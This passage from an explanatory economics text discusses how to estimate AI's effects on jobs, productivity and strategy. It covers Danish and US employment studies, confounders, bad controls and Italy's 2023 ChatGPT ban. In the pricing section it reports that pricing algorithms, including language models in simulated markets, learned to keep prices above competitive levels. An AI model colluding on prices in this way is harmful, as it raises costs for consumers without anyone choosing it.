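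The first version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* used two surveys from late 2023 and 2024, covering 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations. It estimated that any labor market effects were below 1%, according to the review *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025). A revised version followed workers and workplaces for two years after adoption and ruled out effects larger than 2%. The result held for heavy users, early adopters, early-career jobs and workplaces that had invested a lot.

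Work did change in these workplaces. Workers took on new responsibilities for writing content, overseeing AI and connecting it to other systems, according to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* from Chicago Booth, where Humlum teaches. Some workers who used chatbots moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average earnings. The Danish findings therefore belong on the lower rungs of the ladder, because tasks were reorganised but resources did not measurably shift. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a similar pattern in traditional companies, where individuals often became more productive while the organisation changed little.

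Comparisons between workplaces are weaker evidence about the effects of chatbot use than their precise estimates suggest, because many Danes use chatbots without encouragement from their employer. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses a difference of 30 to 35 percentage points in chatbot use between workplaces that encourage it and those that don't. If AI changes hours only through use, a workplace comparison picks up about a third of the effect of use. Ruling out effects of encouragement above 2% would then rule out only effects of use above about 6%. The 2% limit is the right one for claims about official adoption.

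Hours and earnings are also only loosely related to strategy. A Danish bank could close its branches and retrain all its staff as online advisers without changing their hours or pay.

### When competitors adopt pricing algorithms

An earlier case comes closer to strategy than any of these employment studies. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied pricing software that became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. No public record showed which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly changed how often they adjusted prices, by how much, or how quickly they reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if it made several such changes close together.

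The outcome was each station's margin, its price minus the wholesale cost. Stations without a nearby competitor did not raise their margins after adopting. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted, in which case they rose by more than a quarter. The rise took about a year to appear, which suggests that the algorithms gradually learned not to undercut each other.

How a company treats its rivals is part of its strategy. A station sets each price separately, but if it consistently avoids undercutting the station across the road, those decisions form a pattern, even if neither owner chose it. On the ladder, the case begins with changed decisions and ends with a different way of competing. An ordinary comparison can miss this change, since a study of only the stations whose competitor had not adopted would have found no effect on margins.

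The weakest point is the measure of adoption, because the researchers inferred adoption from the stations' pricing and then used it to explain the stations' margins. A station could be counted as an adopter just because a new manager reacted quickly to rivals. Stations also chose whether to adopt, so the researchers used decisions by each brand's headquarters as an instrument. The instrument is valid only if the brand did not change something else that affected margins at the same time.

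Later research suggests that pricing algorithms can raise prices in several ways. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) showed that prices can rise without collusion when one online retailer can respond to its rivals faster than they can respond to it. *Coordinated vs Efficient Prices* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2023) studied software that recommends rents for American apartment buildings. Buildings that used it raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad times. Where more buildings used it, rents were higher even at buildings that didn't. This spillover would make a comparison of the two groups understate the effect on adopters. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models setting prices in simulated markets quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording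 of their instructions changed the prices a lot.

### What a null result rules out

A null result is an estimate that isn't significantly different from zero. Its confidence interval determines whether it rules out a large effect, as in the imaginary study of four adopters.

Meng and Chen calculated which effects some null results on American employment rule out. They recalculated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations rose by about 1% relative to the others, with an interval from roughly −5% to +8%.

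The paper then estimates the largest fall in jobs that AI could plausibly have caused. American workers spent only 4% to 6% of their hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and they reported saving about 0.36 hours for every hour of use. If employers turned all of this saved time into job cuts, an occupation whose workers spend 10% of their time using AI would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. The data are compatible with a slightly larger loss, up to 0.39 hours of work for every hour of AI use, so the null result doesn't rule out that employers cut jobs in proportion to all the time saved.

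This calculation assumes that time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure, and that employment responds the same way everywhere. Meng and Chen also made several of their choices after seeing the results. In one variant, the data seemed to exclude the extreme case when they ran 499 random simulations, but not when they ran almost two million. Their upper limit is too close to 0.36 for a confident conclusion either way.

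The Danish results are more informative. Meng and Chen calculate from them that employers turned at most about 35% to 43% of the time saved into lost early-career jobs, if workers who use chatbots because of encouragement save as much time as other users. They also report that the fall in early-career employment in Denmark was not concentrated at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is hard to reconcile with adoption having caused the fall, though expectations about AI could still have affected employers that had not adopted it.

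A study can also find no effect because it measured too early. If Kharazian and colleagues had stopped three months after adoption, they would have found a gain of just 2% among heavy spenders. The extra patents became statistically clear two years after adoption, and the petrol stations' margins took a year to rise. Changes of strategy probably take longer, since a company has to notice what the tool can do, agree on a new plan and move people and money. A null result after two years is therefore weak evidence about what happens after five. It would be stronger evidence if the yearly estimates stayed close to zero as their confidence intervals narrowed, because a delayed effect should start to show.

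### Why firm comparisons don't give the economy-wide effect

Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell by 9% at adopters relative to other firms. Subtracting the change at non-adopters also removes any effect AI had on both groups, so the result doesn't mean that AI reduced junior employment by 9% across the United States, or even at the adopters. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem.

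From the study's averages, adopters employed about one in eight of the juniors in the sample. These invented scenarios all produce the same estimate of −9 percentage points:

| Scenario | Adopters | Non-adopters | All juniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI affects only adopters | −9% | 0% | −1.1% |
| Non-adopters hire the juniors whom adopters don't | −7.9% | +1.1% | 0% |
| Every firm hires fewer juniors because of AI, and adopters cut most | −14% | −5% | −6.1% |

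The last scenario is especially relevant if expectations caused the fall, because managers at firms without AI also read the news about ChatGPT. Hosseini and Lichtinger can't distinguish these scenarios with their estimate, even if they add more firms.

Acharya and colleagues tried to estimate AI's effect on the economy from its effects on companies. They found that productivity rose by about 8.9% at adopters relative to non-adopters, but also that it fell at non-adopters, perhaps because adopters took their customers. After allowing for that fall, they estimate that AI added about 0.6% to total productivity in a typical year after adoption. The adjustment depends on how much of the non-adopters' decline was due to AI, which they can't determine from this comparison because it has no third group unaffected by AI.

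## What else could have caused the change?

Companies that adopted generative AI tend to differ from other companies in how much their employees work from home and how much they had already spent on software. Either difference could be a confounder. The amount a confounder distorts the estimate depends on how strongly it affects the outcome and how closely it correlates with AI adoption.

### How large the error can be

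Suppose that an outcome Y depends on AI, A, and on another cause, W:

Y = τA + γW + other influences

Here τ is the true effect of AI and γ is the effect of the other cause. Suppose also that W is higher by δ, on average, when A is higher by 1. A researcher who leaves W out gets τ + γδ, because AI receives credit for the part of W that comes along with it. In words:

measured effect = true effect + (effect of the omitted cause × its association with AI)

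Take some invented numbers for the share of new hires who are juniors, with exposure to AI and remote work both measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation more AI lowers the share by 1 percentage point, and one more of remote work lowers it by 4 points. Occupations that are one standard deviation more exposed to AI are also 0.8 more exposed to remote work. A researcher who ignores remote work then gets

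−1 + (−4 × 0.8) = −4.2

This is more than four times the true effect, and a bigger sample would only make the researcher more confident in it.

The error is zero if the omitted cause has no effect on the outcome or no association with AI. An omitted cause can also hide a real effect. If AI lowers the junior share by 1 point, and a subsidy that raises it by 2 points has an association of 0.5 with AI, the measured effect of AI is −1 + (2 × 0.5) = 0.

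### Shocks at the same date

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the companies most likely to use it also went through other changes that year. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists several other possible causes. In March the Federal Reserve began its steepest rise in interest rates in four decades. Job advertisements for software developers peaked early in the year, after a pandemic hiring boom, and then fell sharply. A change in US tax law also required companies to deduct domestic research spending, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. Frank and colleagues call the tax explanation a hypothesis because they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the tax change's effect on jobs.

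To test whether interest rates caused the change, a researcher can measure how sensitive each kind of institution was to rates before generative AI existed, then allow sensitive and insensitive institutions to have different trends in the analysis. A researcher can also run a placebo test, which looks at something that the rival cause should affect and AI should not. Construction is a good placebo for interest rates because it is very sensitive to them and hardly exposed to AI. If high rates caused a fall in hiring, hiring should eventually recover after rates come down.

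Researchers need data from before 2020 to tell whether a fall in headcount is only the end of the pandemic boom. If a company grew from 100 employees to 140 and then shrank back to 100, a study that starts in 2022 would show a fall of 29%, although the company had only returned to its old size. If it shrank to 85, something else must explain the loss of the last 15 employees.

To test whether the tax change explains the result, researchers could use the company's chemists as a placebo group, because the new rule also made them more expensive but coding assistants can't do their work. Researchers can also drop technology companies from the sample and check whether the result still holds.

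### Changes in the same kinds of firm

Remote work, outsourcing and investment in software build up over years, mostly in companies where people work at computers. AI is also most useful in those companies.

Remote work seems to lead to AI adoption. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, estimated the effect using firms that were under pressure to offer remote work because their competitors for staff were likely to offer it. A rise of 10 percentage points in the remote share of a firm's job advertisements in 2021–22 raised the share mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 points. Schubert attributes this to firms with remote work investing in digital systems and technical staff, which then make AI easier to introduce. If remote work also changes whom a firm hires, it would confound estimates of AI's effect on hiring.

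Chatterji and colleagues found that listed companies were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise if they had previously invested more per employee in overheads, research or software. Outside technology and research-heavy industries, only the link with research remained statistically clear.

To separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, a researcher can compare jobs that are more exposed to one than the other. Bank tellers and receptionists are fairly exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, while family therapists can work from home but are less exposed to AI. If AI is the cause, jobs should disappear among the tellers and receptionists but not among the therapists. To test for outsourcing, the researcher can check whether payments to contractors rose as the payroll fell. To account for digital investment, the researcher can match adopters with non-adopters that spent as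 much on software before 2022, then run the same comparison on 2015–19. If the future adopters were already hiring fewer juniors than their matches in those years, generative AI can't have caused that earlier gap.

### Decisions made together with adoption

A new chief executive, a reorganisation or a cost target can arrive at the same institution in the same month as the AI. Earlier trends then reveal nothing, and neither does a list of which industries are sensitive to interest rates. The researcher has to find institutions that made one decision without the other. Suppose that banks closed these shares of their branches:

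| | Bought AI | Did not buy AI |
|---|---|---|
| New chief executive | 9% | 8% |
| Same chief executive | 3% | 2% |

In both rows, AI adds 1 point. But suppose 80% of the banks that bought AI had a new chief executive, compared with 20% of the others. The average adopter then closed 7.8% of its branches and the average non-adopter 3.2%, so a simple comparison would put AI's effect at 4.6 points. The formula gives the same answer, 1 + (6 × 0.6) = 4.6, because a new chief executive adds 6 points and is 60 percentage points more common among adopters.

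Comparing new chief executives who buy AI with new ones who don't is imperfect, because those who buy it may be more ambitious. The comparison is impossible if every new chief executive buys AI.

When an institution adopts AI during a reorganisation, the best comparison may be with its own offices that were reorganised before they got the tool. The effect of a cost target is often visible in the pattern of cuts. If a board asks every department to save 10%, and every department cuts 10% of its posts whether or not it uses AI, the target explains the size of the cut, though AI may still have influenced which posts were cut.

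### The dispute over young workers

Economists have argued about most of these rival causes in trying to explain why hiring of young Americans has fallen in jobs that AI can partly do. Their debate illustrates how hard it is to identify the cause of a striking pattern. But most of the studies compare occupations or industries by their exposure to AI, so even clear evidence that AI caused the fall would not show that adopting it changed any particular company's strategy.

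In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers who had been in the exposed jobs, there were now 89. If those jobs had grown as fast as the others, there would have been 110, so the shortfall is 1 − 89/110, or 19%.

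Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from less hiring, since they were no more likely than before to leave their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these findings are descriptive and that they have not estimated AI's causal effect.

#### Did it start too early?

Frank and colleagues think unemployment risk in occupations exposed to AI began rising before ChatGPT came out. They used unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk that workers in each occupation were claiming benefits. That risk is normally much lower in exposed occupations, such as programming, than in construction, but the gap began to shrink in early 2022. After ChatGPT came out, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off rather than rising faster.

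But unemployment claims aren't a very good test of the payroll finding, because they cover all ages and miss graduates who have never had a job. If companies stopped hiring beginners and laid nobody off, claims would hardly change.

Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Months before ChatGPT was released, the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were getting fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had. The least exposed jobs, which served as a placebo, showed no shortfall. But the same classes were also under-represented in better-paid jobs generally, which suggests a broad problem for graduates.

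Other studies date the change differently. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) analysed 368 million American job advertisements. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used Census Bureau data linking employers to their employees, and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12% over ten quarters. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen re-examined their payroll data in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, after allowing for anything that affected all of a firm's jobs equally.

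| Study | Measure | When the gap opened |
|---|---|---|
| Cerina and colleagues | Junior compared with senior advertisements in exposed occupations | 2021–22 |
| Frank and colleagues | Unemployment claims in exposed occupations | Early 2022 |
| Tucker | Hires aged 22–24 in exposed industries | Just after ChatGPT, with some shifts around the start of the pandemic |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (February) | Employment aged 22–25 in exposed occupations, within firms | 2024 |

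These measures naturally start to fall at somewhat different times, because companies cut job advertisements before hires, and employment falls later still. But a gap that opened in 2021 can't be due to ChatGPT. Hosseini and Lichtinger's explanation, that firms acted on what they expected of AI, fits an immediate drop in hires at the end of 2022 better than adoption does.

In the February note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that the declines before 2024 were probably due at least partly to causes other than AI. The 2024 date fits AI better as a cause, because companies were using it by then, but that date is fragile. In their August paper, they report that the estimates within firms changed more than their other results when they improved how they assigned workers to occupations.

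Their better reply is that the decline went further than the end of a pandemic boom would explain. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and that gain had gone by November 2022. If only a boom had ended, the fall should have stopped there, but the exposed jobs lost about another 17 points. The overall shortfall also grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. This is strong evidence against a temporary shock as the whole explanation, but much weaker evidence against a lasting change such as remote work.

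#### Interest rates

In Frank and colleagues' data, AI exposure seems to have a large effect on unemployment after ChatGPT's release. The effect is no longer significant once their model allows exposed occupations to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's interest rate. A researcher who ignores rates could therefore be badly misled, but this result doesn't show that rates were responsible for the change in unemployment. Rates rose in the same months that AI began to spread, so anything that got worse for exposed occupations over that period would appear to follow rates.

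Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead used estimates of how each occupation had responded to interest rates before 2020. Occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates than average. Controlling for this sensitivity changed the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 17.9 points to 17.8. But those estimates mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may not capture how high rates affected software companies in 2022.

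Tucker's result falls between these. Changes in monetary policy might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment, but they don't explain why hiring dropped so suddenly. Interest rates therefore seem to have contributed to the decline without being its main cause.

#### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) offer the most serious rival explanation in *The Broken Ladder*. They argue that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, so companies that keep it prefer experienced people. Unlike the end of the pandemic boom, this effect could last for years, and it would hurt junior workers far more than senior ones. Using older workers as a placebo group is therefore a poor way to rule out remote work, though it is a good way to rule out shocks that hurt an occupation at every age.

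Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work had a rank correlation of 0.77 across 683 occupations. When they analysed each separately, each seemed to explain the fall in junior hiring about equally well. By 2025, a difference of two standard deviations in either exposure predicted a fall of 4 to 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires. For remote work, two standard deviations is roughly the difference between carpenters and financial analysts.

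When they entered both together, the effect of AI mostly disappeared:

| Change in the junior share of hires, per standard deviation | Entered alone | Entered together |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |
| Remote-work exposure | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |

These figures compare occupations within states or regions, before the pandemic and after 2022. They fit the omitted-variable formula if the association between the AI and remote-work measures is about 0.65. Leaving out remote work gives an AI estimate of −0.41 + (−1.42 × 0.65), or about −1.33. Leaving out AI gives a remote-work estimate of −1.42 + (−0.41 × 0.65), or about −1.69. The association is lower than 0.77, probably because the regression gives more weight to occupations with more hires.

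The formula would hold even if the regression had divided the effect wrongly between the two causes. When two causes are closely correlated, a regression tends to attribute some of the effect of the poorly measured one to the better measured one. Lambert and Schindler tested for this error by simulating data in which AI caused all the damage and remote work caused none. Even when half of the variation in the AI measure was random noise, they wrongly attributed damage to remote work in less than 5% of simulations.

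But the errors may not be random. The AI measure estimates which tasks a language model could speed up, while the remote-work measure records what employers actually offered in 2021–22. If Schubert is right that remote work led firms to adopt AI, the remote-work measure may also predict which firms later used AI. The analysis would then attribute some of AI's effect to remote work.

Lambert and Schindler also looked at actual remote work. Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22 later shifted away from juniors by about 1.0 to 1.3 points more than firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work. They had no comparable data on which firms adopted AI. Their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, so they don't claim to have ruled out large effects of AI on jobs.

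Cerina and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about juniors. Remote-work exposure explained the difference between junior and senior advertisements, which a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to ChatGPT. They also found that total advertisements in the most exposed occupations fell by about 8.6% after ChatGPT, which they regard as an effect of AI. AI may have reduced demand for everyone in those jobs without singling out beginners. According to Frank and colleagues, researchers at the New York Fed found that junior and senior advertisements in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates. Their study, *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026), used advertisements from the same supplier but a different measure of exposure.

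Controlling for remote work makes little difference in the payroll data. With Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers shrinks only from 17.9 points to 15.2. Young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that can't be done from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the young share of new hires. They suspect the studies disagree because they use different data. Lambert and Schindler classify people on LinkedIn by the seniority of their jobs, while the payroll study classifies workers by age. A 24-year-old with a senior job title would count as young in the payroll data but not as junior in the LinkedIn data.

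#### What AI does better at explaining

Some of the payroll findings fit AI better than other explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over, and the effect shrank with age. There was no such decline for working alongside AI. Remote work doesn't obviously explain this difference, but outsourcing might, since a task that can be handed entirely to a chatbot can often go to a contractor too.

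Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found that advertisements for junior software developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to those for senior developers after ChatGPT's release. Mechanical engineering, which they used as a placebo, showed no such fall. This is evidence against a general slump in junior technical hiring. It is weaker evidence against remote work or the end of the boom in software hiring as explanations, because both probably affected mechanical engineers less.

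Education remains a problem for the AI explanation. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap among young workers from 18 points to 9. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work leaves a gap of 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Perhaps the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, so employers hired fewer of them. Or perhaps occupations with many graduates rely more on the textbook knowledge that language models are good at, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35% graduates. But poor schooling can't fully explain the decline, because exposed jobs that rarely require a degree declined too.

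The size of the fall is also uncertain. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in a large Census Bureau survey, with a confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Bureau weighted its survey may explain some of the difference.

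Brynjolfsson and colleagues have shown that young people fell behind in exposed jobs at the firms in their data because of reduced hiring, and that the gap was still growing in 2026. Their critics have shown that some of the decline began before AI could have caused it, and that in some large datasets remote work predicts the shift away from juniors better than AI does. Neither side has established how much of the fall since 2024 is due to AI. If a company relies on experienced staff because beginners learn slowly from home, remote work rather than AI changed its strategy, though the company may well have bought AI too.

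### Comparing adopters instead

Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not would be a better test than comparing occupations that AI might affect. The payroll records don't allow this because ADP removes the firms' identities, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead. They found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. But those states may also have more remote work, which could also explain the fall.

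According to a summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, *AI and Labor Around the World* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) discusses how selection into adoption, poor measurement, anticipation and effects on the wider market make comparisons of adopters difficult.

Measuring firms' adoption of AI instead of their exposure to it doesn't rule out remote work as a rival explanation, because remote work seems to lead firms to adopt AI. Frank and colleagues point out that even Hosseini and Lichtinger's study of adopters shows junior employment across its sample flattening relative to senior employment from mid-2022.

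A triple difference could combine the two approaches. A researcher could compare exposed with less exposed jobs at adopters, and do the same at non-adopters that offered as many remote jobs in 2021–22. If exposed junior jobs fell behind only at the adopters, remote work would be a much less likely explanation. If they fell behind equally at both, adoption would be an unlikely cause, though expectations about AI could still be one.

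### Controls that mislead

Adding controls to rule out rival causes can make the estimate worse if one of those controls is a consequence of adoption, which economists call a bad control.

Matching banks on how many data analysts they had after adoption can remove part of the effect. Suppose AI causes a bank to close 10% of its branches, 8% because it leads the bank to set up a central data unit that takes over the branches' work, and 2% for other reasons. A researcher who compares only banks with equally large data units will find an effect of 2% and miss the reorganisation, which is what a study of strategy is meant to measure.

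A bad control can also create an effect out of nothing. Suppose now that AI has no effect on branches. Half of all banks adopt it, and half of the adopters and half of the non-adopters are in financial trouble. Banks in trouble close 10% of their branches and the others close none. A bank sets up a data unit if it adopts AI, if it is in trouble, or both. Among 100 banks, those with a data unit look like this:

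| | In trouble | Not in trouble | Average share of branches closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted AI | 25 | 25 | 5% |
| Did not adopt | 25 | 0 | 10% |

Across all 100 banks, adopters and non-adopters both closed 5% of their branches, so the simple comparison was right. Controlling for whether a bank has a data unit makes AI seem to prevent closures, because the banks that have a data unit but no AI are all in trouble.

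As in matching, the usual protection is to use only characteristics from before adoption. Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work meets this condition for most firms, since it comes from 2021–22. Remote work in 2025 would not, because a firm that uses AI to coordinate its staff might let more of them work from home. But even an earlier characteristic can be a result of adopting AI, as when a bank sets up a data unit a year before the AI arrives in order to be ready for it.

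The payroll study's figures for the share of graduates date from 2017, so ChatGPT can't have affected them. But education may be part of what makes a job exposed to AI, and using figures from a different date can't solve that problem.

Whether a control is bad also depends on the question. A researcher estimating how AI affected a firm's hiring should control for how much remote work the firm offered before it adopted AI. But if the question is the full effect of remote work, the researcher should not control for whether the firm later adopted AI, because remote work may have led it to do so.

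## When can an outside event or rule stand in for an experiment?

Controls only deal with rival causes that a researcher has thought of and can measure. Another approach is to look for institutions whose access to AI changed for reasons unrelated to their own plans. If a regulator blocks a chatbot over a privacy problem, the companies that lose it didn't choose to be without it. Natural experiments like this one try to imitate random assignment, and every design depends on an assumption:

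| Why access to AI differs | Invented example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of access | A regulator blocks a chatbot in one country | Nothing else changed for the affected companies at the same time |
| Instrument | Some banks' existing software happens to come with AI | Having that software affects the outcome only by making AI use more likely |
| Cut-off | Only companies below a certain size get a subsidy for AI | Companies just above and just below the line are otherwise alike |
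| Random assignment | A lottery decides which companies get the tool | The groups differ only by chance and don't affect each other |

### From a ban to the effect of using AI

Suppose that 60% of a country's companies use a chatbot and that a ban makes half of them stop. Use falls by 30 percentage points, and average output falls by 3% compared with similar companies abroad. The other 70% of companies either never used the chatbot or found a way to keep it, so the ban shouldn't have affected them. The whole fall must then come from the 30% that stopped, which means that they lost 3% ÷ 0.30 = 10% of their output. In general:

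effect on those whose use changed = change in the outcome due to the event ÷ change in use due to the event

The ban is the instrument, and the 10% applies only to the companies that stopped using the chatbot, which econometricians call "compliers". It doesn't measure how much the companies that kept the chatbot would have lost without it. This seriously limits its use for studying strategy, because a company that had rebuilt its customer service around the chatbot would probably try hard to keep it. The estimate would then leave out the companies whose strategies AI had changed most.

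The ban also has to change use by a reasonable amount. If it cut use by only 3 percentage points, the researcher would divide by 0.03, and an error of 0.3% in measured output would become an error of 10% in the effect. And it can't lead companies to start using the chatbot, for example after reading about it in the news, because the formula would count those companies with the wrong sign.

The hardest condition to defend is the exclusion restriction, which requires that the ban affect output only by changing use of the chatbot. Suppose staff waste time looking for ways round the ban, and this causes 1 of the 3 points of lost output. The true effect of losing the chatbot is then 2% ÷ 0.30 = 6.7%, not 10%. Researchers can measure how much a ban changed use, but they have to argue for the exclusion restriction because data can't prove it.

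### Comparing institutions on either side of a line

A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a cut-off in a rule. Suppose a government pays for AI tools at companies with fewer than 250 employees, and 60% of companies just below the cut-off use AI, compared with 20% just above it. If the companies just below also put 2 percentage points more of their budgets into new kinds of business, dividing that difference by the difference in AI use gives an effect of 2 ÷ 0.40 = 5 percentage points for companies that the subsidy persuaded to adopt. Because a company's size may also affect its budget, researchers usually fit a separate line to the data on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

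The comparison fails if companies can choose their side of the line, for example by not hiring a 250th employee. An unusually large number of companies with exactly 249 employees would suggest that this is happening. The comparison also fails if other rules change at the same point. In the European Union, 250 employees would be a bad cut-off because many other benefits for smaller companies end there.

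Even a perfect cut-off only lets us estimate the effect for institutions near it, so we couldn't use this one to estimate the effect on a bank with 50,000 employees. The design also needs many cases close to the cut-off. Economists could use it to study American bombing in the Vietnam War because the military had scored thousands of hamlets, but no country has enough tax authorities to study them this way.

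### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI discovered a security flaw that let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on March 31 and restored access on April 28. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that the regulator acted over privacy rather than economics and that no press article had warned of a ban. Italian companies therefore hadn't chosen to lose ChatGPT and had no time to prepare.

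The ChatGPT ban is about as good as natural experiments get, yet researchers who studied its effects on GitHub, a website where software developers store and share code, disagree about whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italian developers with Austrian and French ones. They reported that output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. They measured output as the chance that a developer published a new software release on a given day. That chance averaged 2.4% and fell by 1.2 percentage points, but only among developers who listed an organisation on their profiles. The sample had just under a thousand such Italians, so about a dozen fewer of them published a release on each of the two days. Their total activity on GitHub did not change significantly.

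The later version of the paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced this result. It used a larger sample and found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced developers, defined as those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became more productive without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Experienced developers resolved fewer reported problems, though this result was only marginally significant. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023 and that beginners couldn't spot the mistakes.

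Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners. They tracked developers from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Output, the total of new projects, code updates and proposed changes, fell 6.4% during the ban. Among the newest quarter of users it fell 15.2% and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. Developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, another marginally significant result.

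| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time under the ban | Two working days | Four working days | Four weeks |
| Overall effect of the ban | Releases half as likely (developers with an organisation) | None significant | 6.4% less output |
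| Effect on less experienced developers | No significant change in releases (accounts created after 2016) | 8% to 9% more likely to produce something on a given day | 15.2% less output |

#### Why the answers differ

Study length can't be the main reason for the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short a time to see the effects of losing ChatGPT, because software development goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. But their own estimate for the first week of the ban is already a fall of 7.9%, larger than the average for all four weeks. The studies also used different comparison countries and definitions of experience, and Bonabi and colleagues matched Italian developers with similar foreign ones. None of these differences obviously explains why beginners did better in one study and worse in the other.

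The results may also be less certain than they look. Both research teams clustered their standard errors by developer rather than by country, so the errors don't account for anything else that happened in Italy in early April 2023 and affected many developers at once. Kreitmeir and Raschky checked one such possibility, that Italians usually behave differently in the week before Easter, by looking at the same week in 2022, and found little sign of it.

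Nobody recorded which developers used ChatGPT, so the studies can estimate the effect of the ban but not the effect of ChatGPT itself. That would require dividing the ban's effect by the change in use. If the ban cut use by 30 percentage points, a 6.4% fall in output implies that developers who stopped using ChatGPT lost about 21% of their output. If it cut use by only 10 points, they would have lost 64%, which is hard to believe.

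#### Getting round the ban

Many Italians tried to keep using ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban. Use of a hard-to-block part of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9% over the week.

Getting round the ban can distort the results in two opposite ways. Developers who kept using ChatGPT make the ban look less harmful than a real loss of access would have been. In the example with a 10% effect, a researcher who wrongly assumed that all of the 60% who used ChatGPT had stopped would calculate 3% ÷ 0.60 = 5%, half of the true effect. But setting up a VPN takes time, which makes the ban look more harmful. Kreitmeir and Raschky originally thought this probably explained the two-day fall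 in releases. If so, the fall reflected the time developers lost getting round the ban, not the value of ChatGPT.

Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out VPNs by looking at the first week alone, reasoning that few people would have had one by then. The surge in searches and Tor use makes this unconvincing. Their argument about rival chatbots is stronger. Google's Bard didn't launch in the European Union until July 2023, and Claude not until 2024, although Kreitmeir and Raschky write that developers could switch to either. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was available throughout. Bonabi and colleagues found similar falls in output in programming languages that Copilot supported and those it didn't, so they doubt that many developers switched to it.

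#### Share prices

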